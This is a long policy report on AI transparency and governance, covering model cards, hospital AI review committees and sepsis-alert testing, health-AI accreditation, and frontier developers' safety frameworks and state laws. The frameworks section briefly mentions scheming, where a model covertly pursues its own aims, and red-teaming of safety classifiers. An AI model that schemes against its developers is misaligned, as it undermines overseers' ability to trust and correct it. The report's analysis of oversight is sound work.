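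Documentation of limitations has either more than doubled since 2022 or fallen by about a quarter, depending on which 2022 models we use for comparison. Liang and colleagues found limitations in 17.4% of cards in 2022, and Erfan and colleagues found them for 16.7% of models in 2026. These figures are close but not directly comparable, because the 2022 figure leaves out every model without a card. If we include those models and count them as having no stated limitations, the 2022 figure falls to about 7.5%. If we use only the 1,000 most downloaded models of 2022, it rises to 22.1%.

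The studies' findings are more consistent on which subjects developers neglect. In all three, cards included some technical details, such as a model's training or architecture, much more often than information that would help a user judge the model's risks. *AI Transparency Atlas*, for instance, found that more than 80% of cards didn't cover interpretability, or how far people can understand why a model gives the answers it does.

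### From model cards to system cards

Frontier developers have expanded the model card into the system card, a long report on a model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included one, which covered outside experts' tests of the model. But the technical report omitted the model's size, the computing power used to train it and how OpenAI assembled the training data.

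A typical Hugging Face card gives details of the training but little about the risks, while a frontier company's card does the opposite. In both cases developers seem to publish what is easy for them to share. Someone who has adapted an open model at home already has the training settings but has no safety team. A frontier company has staff who test for dangers, but publishing how it trains its models could help its rivals.

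*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores the developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the index added new questions and companies that year, so the fall doesn't show that the same companies became much more secretive. Companies tend to publish their evaluations of capabilities and risks, but they are weaker on explaining their methods, involving outsiders and giving others enough information to reproduce the results. They also say little about whether the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell how much of a high score is due to memorization.

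The index also scored five leading developers in the Frontier Model Forum, and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The online retailer in Ren and colleagues' interviews took a similar attitude toward its regulators. If the researchers are right, publishing a ranking may improve the worst disclosures without producing many good ones.

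### When a regulator required the cards

Developers on Hugging Face can leave any section of a model card empty. HTI-1, the US rule behind the 31 disclosures, took this choice away from the makers of certified health-records software. Vendors didn't have to offer predictive tools, but those that did had to give users enough information to judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe (Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

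Some of the 31 required items were older than the rule. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that clinical decision support software already had to come with the names of its developer and funder. HTI-1 added items such as uses to avoid, descriptions of the training and test data, and whether the tool used particular demographic data about patients. Much of what it added matches the 2018 card, and what had been a voluntary proposal was a condition of certification about six years later.

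In December 2025 ONC, which runs the certification programme, proposed another rule, HTI-5, which would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and drop its own model-card requirements. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final version removed only 14 criteria. ONC still dropped the model cards, along with a duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and the requirements remain in force until then.

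ONC justified the proposal by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Its reasons for the final decision, as summarised by Nonalgorithmic, were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor software.

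The finding about clinicians is a good reason to redesign the cards, but a weak reason to abolish them. Few airline passengers read an aircraft's maintenance log, but it protects them because engineers read it. Better evidence would come from comparing how well hospitals chose and monitored their tools with and without the cards. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it, so the lack of demonstrated benefit isn't strong evidence that there was none.

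### Empty fields or lock-in

Differences in developers' resources and incentives explain the thin documentation on Hugging Face better than the site's template does. Nearly every developer there has encountered the template, and many of its sections are left empty, but it doesn't lock anyone in. A developer who wants to report results by group can add a heading to a text file without waiting for others to do the same. Developers of the most popular models use the same site and cover limitations in their cards more than twice as often as the average developer.

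A bill of materials is the most obvious alternative to the model card, but developers can have both. The OWASP program takes much of its information from the card, so improving the card also improves the bill of materials.

The template could still become an obstacle. Some tools already write parts of the card and others read its labelled fields, which is an early form of increasing returns. If a better format appeared that these tools couldn't read, developers might stay with the old one for that reason alone. The template also affects what people regard as a complete card. Liang and colleagues took their categories from it, and a study that does this can report high completion rates even if no card gives results by group.

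For now, developers have widely adopted the format but not the laborious parts of the practice. Copying a layout is easy, whereas finding out where a model fails takes time and may produce bad news. Hugging Face could test how much the template matters by asking a random half of new developers to name one known failure before they publish. If most gave a specific answer, a small change to the form would have made a large difference. If most pasted in a disclaimer, the problem would be that they hadn't tested their models or didn't want to discuss the results.

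Clinical software will soon provide its own test. From 28 December, vendors can stop publishing the 31 items, but hospitals can still ask for them in contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. If vendors keep naming the developer and intended use but drop known risks and test results, their cards will have much the same gaps as those on Hugging Face.

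## Hospital AI committees: who can experiment and who bears the risk

Even with a complete model card, a hospital can't be sure how well a sepsis alert will work on its own patients. In the United States, the job of finding out has fallen mostly to hospitals. Their AI committees are a good test of two premises in the argument for letting practitioners go first: that practitioners can run trials, and that failed trials harm few outsiders.

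### Why hospitals check AI tools themselves

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, which can include software. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To be excluded, a program must not analyse medical images or signals. It must use medical information about the patient to make recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to check the basis for each one so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

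A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline behind the suggestion can meet all these conditions. A sepsis alert is a harder case because a nurse may have to act quickly on a score she can't retrace. Hospitals used such alerts for years without FDA review. The FDA said in 2022 guidance, which it has since revised, that software that warns of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis is a medical device.

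The Act also excludes administrative software, which hospitals are adopting quickly. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67% in a year, and the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61%.

Hospitals would need to do some checking of their own even if the FDA reviewed every AI tool. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* notes that a tool's performance can change when its developer updates it or when its input data change. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, which describes the programme at UW Health in Wisconsin, concludes that the health system is ultimately accountable for safe deployment.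 For generative AI, the basic framework for federal review is still under discussion. The American Hospital Association sent the FDA recommendations on possible frameworks in October 2026, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

Fierce Healthcare's *Health systems struggle to put AI governance policies in place* describes a poll of 35 leaders at 34 health systems, apparently from late 2023. Only 16% had a system-wide policy specifically for AI, and several said they were waiting for federal regulations before writing one. This resembles free-riding, though these hospitals were relying on the government rather than on other hospitals. Many others were starting with a committee and leaving the policy until later. One chief technology officer doubted that the organisation would ever write a policy, since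 it would be out of date as soon as it was finished.

### One tool from request to retirement

The Duke University Health System has one of the better-documented procedures, which Bedoya and colleagues described in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (2022). A tool goes through development, silent evaluation, effectiveness evaluation and general deployment, with checkpoints along the way. In *Advancing Healthcare AI Governance* (2024), Hussein, Zink and colleagues reviewed 22 published schemes for governing AI in healthcare and noted that Duke was already using its scheme, which covered 52 models at the time of publication.

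In a hypothetical case, a doctor asks the committee for a sepsis alert. The committee first asks what problem the alert would solve. If nurses already spot most cases but then wait hours for a doctor, another warning won't help much. It also asks the vendor which patients' records the model was trained on, and whether those patients resemble the hospital's own.

During silent evaluation, the alert runs on the records of current patients, but the staff treating them don't see its output. Over three months, the alert catches 45 of 60 sepsis cases, but it goes off 300 times, so only 15% of its warnings are right. The committee tries a higher threshold on the same data and finds that the alert would have caught 42 cases with 168 warnings, of which 25% were right. The higher threshold would miss three more cases but halve the number of false alarms. The committee accepts this because staff are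 more likely to respond to an alert that is right more often.

Two wards then start using the alert, and the committee checks whether their patients get antibiotics sooner. An accurate alert can still fail at this point, perhaps because it goes off when staff are already treating the patient. If the alert helps, the hospital trains the rest of its staff and switches it on everywhere.

A year later, the laboratory changes how it records a blood test, and the share of cases the tool catches falls from 70% to 45%. The committee asks the vendor for a repair, doesn't get one, and retires the tool. The committee has to tell the staff clearly that it has been retired, because a nurse who has come to rely on the alert may take its absence as a sign that a patient is well.

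Silent evaluation makes the premise about harm much easier to accept. As long as nobody acts on the alert, its mistakes can't affect treatment, so a hospital can learn from a failed trial at very little risk to patients. Once the alert goes live, patients bear the risk of its mistakes. Research on patients normally needs an ethics board's approval, but a hospital can usually install a purchased tool as part of its ordinary operations, so it can skip the silent stage if it lacks the staff or the patience.

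### Three types of governance

Few hospitals had anything like Duke's procedure when researchers first asked. Nong, Hamasha and colleagues (2024), in *How Academic Medical Centers Govern AI Prediction Tools*, interviewed 17 people at 13 academic medical centres, which are hospitals or health systems tied to medical schools. The interviews took place between October 2022 and January 2023. Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* summarises the three types of governance they found:

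- **Well-defined:** the centre has explicit and thorough procedures for reviewing AI tools.
- **Emerging:** the centre is adapting procedures it already had for health records or older decision-support software.
- **Interpersonal:** one person decides whether to use a tool, without consistent requirements for evaluating it.

In an interview for Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025), Nong described one approach as having a standing committee review every tool involving AI. At a centre with interpersonal governance, by contrast, a sepsis alert might get a thorough review or hardly any, depending on who was in charge.

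Variety like this is useful as an experiment only if someone compares the results, and a centre with no consistent evaluation has few results to compare. The interpersonal type also depends on individuals, so the practice may end when they leave. *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024), a companion paper from the same interviews, found that only four of the 13 centres prioritised bias or equity when they reviewed tools, and that those four generally relied on an individual's personal interest.

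The companion paper also shows what a good review can find. One centre was considering a model that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, so that clinics could double-book their slots. The reviewers looked at the model's inputs, including race and religion, but they were more worried that the patients who missed appointments were often people who used wheelchairs or had no transport. If those patients did come, someone else would be booked into their slot. Testing the model's accuracy wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the harm came from what the clinic planned to do with a correct prediction. The model was also a scheduling tool, the kind of administrative software that hospitals are adopting quickly and the FDA doesn't review.

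Money was limited even at these centres. One interviewee described a team made up of their own time, a faculty member's time and half of a statistician's, and said paying for it was the hardest part. Interviewees were more worried about community hospitals, which they said tended to use vendors' tools as supplied. These were second-hand impressions, since nobody from a community hospital took part. The sample was also small and the interviews are now about four years old, so the study is better evidence of how governance varied than of how common each type is today.

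### Which hospitals test on their own patients

A 2025 *Health Affairs* article by Nong and other researchers gives a better idea of how much ability varies, using national survey answers from 2,425 acute-care hospitals. About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, but only 44% had done so for bias, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: Hospitals Need to Improve Accuracy, Bias Measurement in AI*.

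*Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025) summarises findings that the hospitals most likely to test had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models. Rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to use AI at all. This exposes fewer of their patients to untested tools, but it also means that these patients miss out on tools that work.

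Chang and colleagues, who work for the federal government, compared that survey with the next year's. Among hospitals that used AI, the share that tested all or most of their models rose in 2024, as the table shows.

| Share of hospitals with predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
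| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |

The share of organisations with the better practice rose, which is what we would expect if the others were only delayed, and it counts against lock-in. But nearly all of the growth was in how thoroughly hospitals tested, and the share that tested any models at all barely changed. Hospitals that already did some testing seem to have extended it to more of their tools, while few others started. We can't tell from two years of data whether the others will follow.

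In 2024, 15% of hospitals said they didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested for bias. These answers are worrying because the survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology. Chang and colleagues also found that 66% of hospitals held a committee or task force for predictive AI accountable for evaluation, often alongside department heads or executives. When several groups are in charge, they may check one another's work, or each may assume another group has done it.

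Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, and only about half replied in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to allow for differences between hospitals that replied and those that didn't. But the survey can't distinguish a careful study of 200 sepsis cases from a quick look at a vendor's dashboard, since a hospital could describe either as an evaluation.

The gap in use is wider than the gap in testing. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Of the hospitals using it, 80% got at least some of their models from the company that supplied their health record system. Hussein and colleagues found that published guidance was least helpful for this kind of purchase. Of the articles they tabulated, ten gave advice on developing a model and only four on evaluating one from outside. They also found that the guidance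 tended to assume the staff and money of a large academic centre. They proposed a five-level scale on which a small practice could start with modest requirements.

### What one hospital's test of a sepsis alert found

The best-known local test is now dated, but it shows what hospitals that didn't run their own tests could have been missing. Epic, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, had built a sepsis model used by hundreds of hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

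One measure of such a model is how often it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. Epic's figures for the model were between 76% and 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. They also looked at how the alert would perform at a threshold within Epic's recommended range. The results, scaled down to 1,000 hospital stays, were roughly as follows.

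| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| Patient did not have sepsis | 159 | 775 |

The sepsis alert missed two-thirds of the cases, and staff would have had to look at about eight patients for each case it caught. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the alert and had not received antibiotics in time.

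Wong and colleagues compared scores with medical records but didn't measure whether the alert hurt anyone. If the alert misses a case, it does no extra harm as long as staff watch their patients as closely as before. The alert can do harm if staff relax because it hasn't gone off, or if they ignore a real alarm after many false ones. A hospital that hadn't run a similar test wouldn't have known to guard against either problem, so it was in effect experimenting on its patients without recording the result.

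Hundreds of hospitals had installed the same product, so a weakness in it could affect patients at all of them. Brandeis's image of a laboratory whose failures stay inside it therefore doesn't fit this case very well. The product's wide use also made Michigan's test unusually valuable, because the other hospitals could learn from it for free. Free-riding didn't prevent the test, probably because academic researchers gain from publishing a striking result even when others use it. Community hospitals don't get that reward, so we shouldn't expect many tests of this kind from hospitals without researchers.

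Epic disputed the findings but later changed the model. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company had revised the model's data and its definition of when sepsis begins, and now recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures therefore don't describe the alert that Epic sells today. The published test seems to have contributed to a better product, which is the benefit improvised practice is supposed to bring. But the new advice is hardest to follow for the hospitals that were least able to test the old version, such as a rural clinic with 12 sepsis cases a year, which are too few to train a model.

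### Attempts to pool experience

Clinics with few cases could estimate an alert's true catch rate more precisely by sharing data. For the clinic whose alert caught 6 of 12 cases, the plausible range is about 25% to 75%. If ten such clinics combined their records and the alert caught 60 of 120 cases, the range would shrink to about 41% to 59%. The clinics could then conclude that the alert performs worse for them than the 82% at the large hospital. But the clinics would have to be alike, and each would need someone to collect the data in the same way.

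Most attempts at pooling have shared procedures instead of results. An early one was the Health AI Partnership, a collaboration in which Duke has played a leading part. Its researchers, Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023), interviewed 89 people in healthcare and related fields about how organisations adopt AI. They identified eight decision points, from choosing a problem to updating or retiring the tool. A hospital can use these as a checklist, so it doesn't have to discover for itself that someone must plan for the tool's retirement. But knowing how to make these decisions is harder than knowing which ones to make, and 89 interviews can't show whether hospitals that follow the steps have safer patients.

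Technical help would address the other half of the problem. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that Nong pointed to the regional centres the federal government once set up to help medical practices adopt electronic records. A similar centre for AI could test a common sepsis alert on records from all the small hospitals in its region. Such centres would need public money or a levy on vendors, because the hospitals that most need the help are the least able to pay for it.

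The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include large health systems and technology companies, proposed a more ambitious system, a network of "assurance laboratories" that would test AI products for everyone. Under President Biden, federal health officials were closely involved with the coalition. But in 2024, Republican members of Congress objected that big companies could help judge their smaller rivals' products. In October 2025, officials in the Trump administration's health department, including Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill, made clear publicly that CHAI didn't have the department's support.

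The dispute was mainly about who should run the tests, since both sides could have agreed that hospitals need comparable ones. The worry about capture is reasonable, because a large company can afford more demanding tests than a start-up and may favour them for commercial reasons as well as for safety. But blocking the laboratories didn't give small hospitals another way to find out whether a tool works. An independent, publicly funded laboratory might have addressed the worry about capture, but it would have expanded the government's role, which the administration was trying to reduce.

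The Joint Commission (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would work with CHAI. It has a much wider reach than CHAI, evaluating more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes. The two issued guidance on 17 September, according to Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance* (2025). To prepare, the Joint Commission had surveyed the hospitals it accredits, held a meeting with groups from across healthcare and reviewed existing frameworks.

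To keep monitoring affordable, the guidance advises hospitals to check tools more often if they influence clinical decisions and less often if they only help with paperwork. Hospitals can use their existing quality and safety teams, and vendors can do some of the monitoring. Before buying a tool, hospitals should also ask whether the vendor would test or adjust it on a sample that represents their own patients. This is practical advice for a small hospital, although a vendor that monitors its own product has a conflict of interest.

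The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI also want hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, which would share the lessons without naming the hospital. This might overcome the reluctance to publish bad news that Ganguli and colleagues described in AI laboratories. ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, has since opened its own reporting network to AI errors and malfunctions (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). The usual definition of a patient safety event includes anything that could have caused harm (Duke-Margolis, 2026, white paper on monitoring clinical AI), so a hospital could report that an alert missed a case even if a nurse noticed in time.

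Such reports help find faults but are a poor way to compare products. If the network receives twelve reports about one alert and three about another, the first may be worse, or it may be in use at more hospitals or have users who are better at noticing mistakes. A hospital that never checks its alert will have little to report, even if the alert is unsafe.

### From guidance to certificates

According to the guidance, CHAI would write detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission would build a voluntary certification programme on them. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that more than 100 organisations, including community health centres, helped develop the playbooks. The playbooks have eight elements, including risk assessment and management of outside suppliers, and each hospital is meant to interpret them for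 its own circumstances.

CHAI published the playbooks in 2026, about a week before the Joint Commission launched its certificate. Fierce Healthcare reports that the playbooks supply the framework for earning it. Hospitals therefore had almost no time to try the finished playbooks before they became a route to certification. Many had used similar procedures for years, so the content had been tested to some extent. But CHAI codified these procedures by consulting people, as Schuett and colleagues did in their survey of AI specialists. Nobody had first compared patients' outcomes at hospitals that followed different procedures.

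Hackensack Meridian Health earned the first certificate in July 2026, after the Joint Commission assessed its governance, staff training, privacy safeguards, monitoring, communication with patients, and handling of risk and bias. The guidance covers much the same subjects.

URAC, another healthcare accreditor, started its own programme in 2025, with separate requirements for users and developers of AI. According to slides by its president, Griffin (2026), users must show that they have governance, clinical oversight, data protection, staff training and measures against bias. URAC assesses developers on areas such as transparent design and how they manage their models' risks. Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI* reports that the programme also evaluates performance monitoring.

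In August 2026, a population-health company, an AI consultancy and a specialty pharmacy business became the first three organisations to earn URAC's health care AI accreditation (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). None was a hospital. The process led the consultancy, RediMinds, to write formal rules on employees' use of unapproved AI tools and restrict the data they could enter into public chatbots. This is modest evidence that an assessor can improve a practice as well as describe it. URAC warns that its accreditation doesn't certify that an AI system is safe or effective.

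The American College of Radiology's programme, announced in December 2026, is narrower and looks more closely at how individual tools are introduced. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the programme will assess local acceptance testing, in which a facility checks a tool on site before relying on it. Facilities will also have to keep an inventory of the AI they use. The programme covers imaging AI regulated by the FDA and some that isn't, and it builds on a practice guideline the college wrote with a society for imaging informatics.

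| | Joint Commission | URAC | American College of Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can apply** | Any healthcare organisation | Users and developers of healthcare AI | Radiology facilities |
| **Shared subjects** | Governance, data, monitoring, training | Governance, data, monitoring, training | Governance, data, monitoring, training |
| **Notable addition** | Informing patients about AI | Separate requirements for developers | Local acceptance testing and an inventory of tools |
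| **Progress by December 2026** | First health system certified in July | First three organisations accredited in August | Ten pilot sites due in early 2027 |

### Whether rival certifiers reduce the variation

A hospital preparing for any of the three programmes would need someone in charge of AI, rules for patient data, trained staff and a way to monitor its tools. This should help most at centres of the interpersonal type, where everything depended on one person. If the certificates spread, fewer centres should rely on one person in this way, even though no law forbids it.

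They could still leave the most important differences between hospitals in place. Suppose two certified hospitals use the same sepsis alert. One reviews 200 cases a year and changes the threshold when the results get worse, while the other just files a monthly chart from the vendor. An assessor who checks only that a monitoring process exists would pass both. Model cards on Hugging Face had a similar weakness.

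Competition between certifiers could lower or raise standards. A hospital that wants a certificate mainly for its marketing will prefer the easiest one to get, and a certifier that depends on fees may be tempted to offer it. But if the radiology programme shows that ordinary facilities can manage local acceptance testing, hospitals and insurers may ask why other certificates don't require as much. One certifier's best requirement would then become the minimum for the rest, much as in Dorf and Sabel's rolling rules. This depends on buyers knowing what each certificate covers, and most patients won't know that.

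For now, the programmes overlap less than one might expect from their names. URAC's first recipients were companies that a hospital might hire or buy from, and the radiology programme covers one department. The main risk is that a hospital documents the same imaging tool twice in two formats. The certifiers could avoid this by accepting each other's evidence on subjects such as data security and staff training, and inspecting only the parts that differ.

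The Joint Commission has the best chance of imposing one format, because so many hospitals already deal with it and can use its ordinary accreditation to qualify for Medicare. If it moved the AI requirements from the voluntary certificate into that accreditation, most hospitals would find them hard to refuse. Many more hospitals would be covered, but if a requirement was weak, it would become fixed across the country. Hospitals with a more demanding procedure would have less reason to keep it.

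The certificates would be more useful if certifiers also asked every hospital that uses a particular alert to report the number of cases, the share the alert caught and the number of false alarms, using the same definition of sepsis. A certifier could then combine the cases from similar small clinics and send them the result. The radiology college could try this first. If several of its ten pilot sites use the same imaging tool, their acceptance tests would show how much the tool's performance varies between sites, and therefore how far one site can rely on another's test.

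## Company safety frameworks: what lawmakers took from them

A hospital can still decline an AI certificate, but the largest AI developers must now have a safety framework. One company published the first framework in 2023 as a voluntary policy, and California, New York and Illinois have since written the practice into law. Frameworks are therefore a test of the premise that whoever codifies a practice picks the best version and can revise it later.

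### How a framework works

A framework connects a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, the safeguards the developer must then have in place, and a decision about whether to go ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a current example. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

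Anthropic promises to keep protections in place for models at this threshold. Classifiers block dangerous exchanges, with exemptions for trusted users. Red-teamers and outside bounty hunters look for ways around them, and security controls make the model harder to steal. In regular published Risk Reports, Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks.

The test is the vaguest part. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose students in a trial complete 3 of 10 steps of a harmless laboratory task without a model's help and 6 of 10 with it. One developer could call this significant help and another modest help, and each would be following its own framework.

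The threshold for automated AI research is more exact. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years' progress happens in one, and the cause is probably that AI is doing much of the research. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, the combined gain is ninefold. At double speed, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. Someone at Anthropic still has to judge whether automation caused the change.

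### From one company's policy to an international promise

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, was the first of its kind from any company, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A month later, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine practices for developers to consider. Many leading companies had already promised six of them in July. Another, "responsible capability scaling", closely resembled Anthropic's new policy. The government stressed that it wasn't requiring any particular combination of the practices.

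The UK government's advice on some of the nine practices was demanding. The government suggested thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them, which would have settled the argument about the students. It also suggested setting lower warning thresholds, so that a developer wouldn't pass the dangerous threshold before its safeguards were ready. It advised developers to prepare to pause in case the safeguards weren't ready, and to arrange outside verification.

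At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 (Pistillo 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, puts the number of signatories at twenty. By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks. The promise spread the practice widely, but if CSIS's count and Williams and Freund's are both right, at least eight signatories still had no framework.

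The frameworks also differed in what they covered. Pistillo describes complaints that OpenAI's 2023 framework relied on ambiguous phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". The framework also didn't cover scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, although OpenAI's later models raised that concern. Anthropic had left its highest thresholds undefined. In 2026 Williams and Freund found that only Anthropic explained in a structured way why it had decided to go ahead with its models.

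Outside raters have found the frameworks generally weak. CSIS cites an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management.

### How Anthropic loosened its promise

Until version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop developing and deploying stronger models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped its unilateral promise to protect more capable future models against theft by governments, and now recommends that protection for the whole industry.

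Anthropic's main reason for the revision was that if it paused while its rivals carried on, less careful developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The ten laboratories that wouldn't change protocol alone faced a similar problem. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a high threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

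The revision also raised one threshold. Previously, if a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 replaced this threshold with one based on a doubling of AI progress, and Anthropic no longer promises to make such a case.

In return, Anthropic introduced a public list of safety goals, along with Risk Reports that also cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but changed their minds because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that Anthropic largely reports on itself. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments.

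Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote had always allowed the company to relax its safeguards in some circumstances, and the company had broadened this exception in 2024. But Anthropic had also let people believe the promise was binding, so the critics have a point.

The change in Anthropic's default may matter more than the loss of its promise. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will add the most expensive safeguards if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. If two developers both follow the old rule, each starts with strong safeguards, sees that the other has them too, and keeps them. If both follow the new rule, each waits for the other, and both can stay at the lower level even though they would prefer to strengthen their safeguards together.

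This is a danger for the industry because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Anthropic has promised to try to match a rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar, but that helps only after a rival has adopted them.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A company can therefore pause releases without having promised to. It can also resume them when it likes, and it can keep developing stronger models during the pause.

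Haykel and Kimball write in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. The paper is from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for binding rules.

### Principles first, rules later

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A law that copied any of them in detail would soon have been outdated. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to avoid this.

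Schuett and colleagues distinguish principles, such as a duty to make frontier AI safe and secure, from rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make clear what developers must do, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. For each of the UK's nine practices, they ask how specific a requirement should be and who should specify it.

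They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. The requirements should then probably become more specific over time. For the weapons threshold, a statute could require developers to keep the risk of misuse low, while a regulator judges whether each company's safeguards are good enough. Once specialists agree on a reliable test, a standards body could publish it as a voluntary standard, and the regulator could later make it compulsory.

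The advice rests on seven assumptions. It assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to invent better ones, but that their incentives differ from the public interest. It also assumes that regulators lack expertise and information, that they can still judge a company's practice better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start.

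The plan needs oversight because of its assumption about incentives. A company knows its own technology best, so it makes sense to let it design its own safeguards, but if it also gains from weak ones, someone else has to check them. A legislature that adopted the principles without the oversight would be following only the easier part of the advice.

### What the three states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large frontier developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. CSIS's comparison shows that the laws' other requirements differ.

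| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the framework** | Each developer | Each developer | Each developer |
| **Time to report a serious incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| **Time to report an imminent threat to life** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Outside audit** | Optional, but developers must say whether they used one | Optional, but developers must say whether they used one | Compulsory every year |
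| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | No | Yes |

Each state sets uniform requirements for incident reports because a legislature can set a deadline without knowing how to make a model safe. Schuett and colleagues would allow this kind of requirement as a rule from the start. A safety framework depends on knowledge of how to make a model safe, and that knowledge is missing, so the states leave most of the framework's content to the developer.

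The Illinois audit requirement combines a central standard with companies' own practices. Every covered developer must be audited, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, but each developer writes the framework that the auditor examines. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its framework even if the framework is weak.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers that operate in California, New York and Illinois to follow the strictest common standard everywhere rather than keep three separate procedures. If so, a company would report serious incidents within 72 hours, as New York requires, and have the yearly audit that Illinois requires. California would then get some of the benefit of both rules without changing its law.

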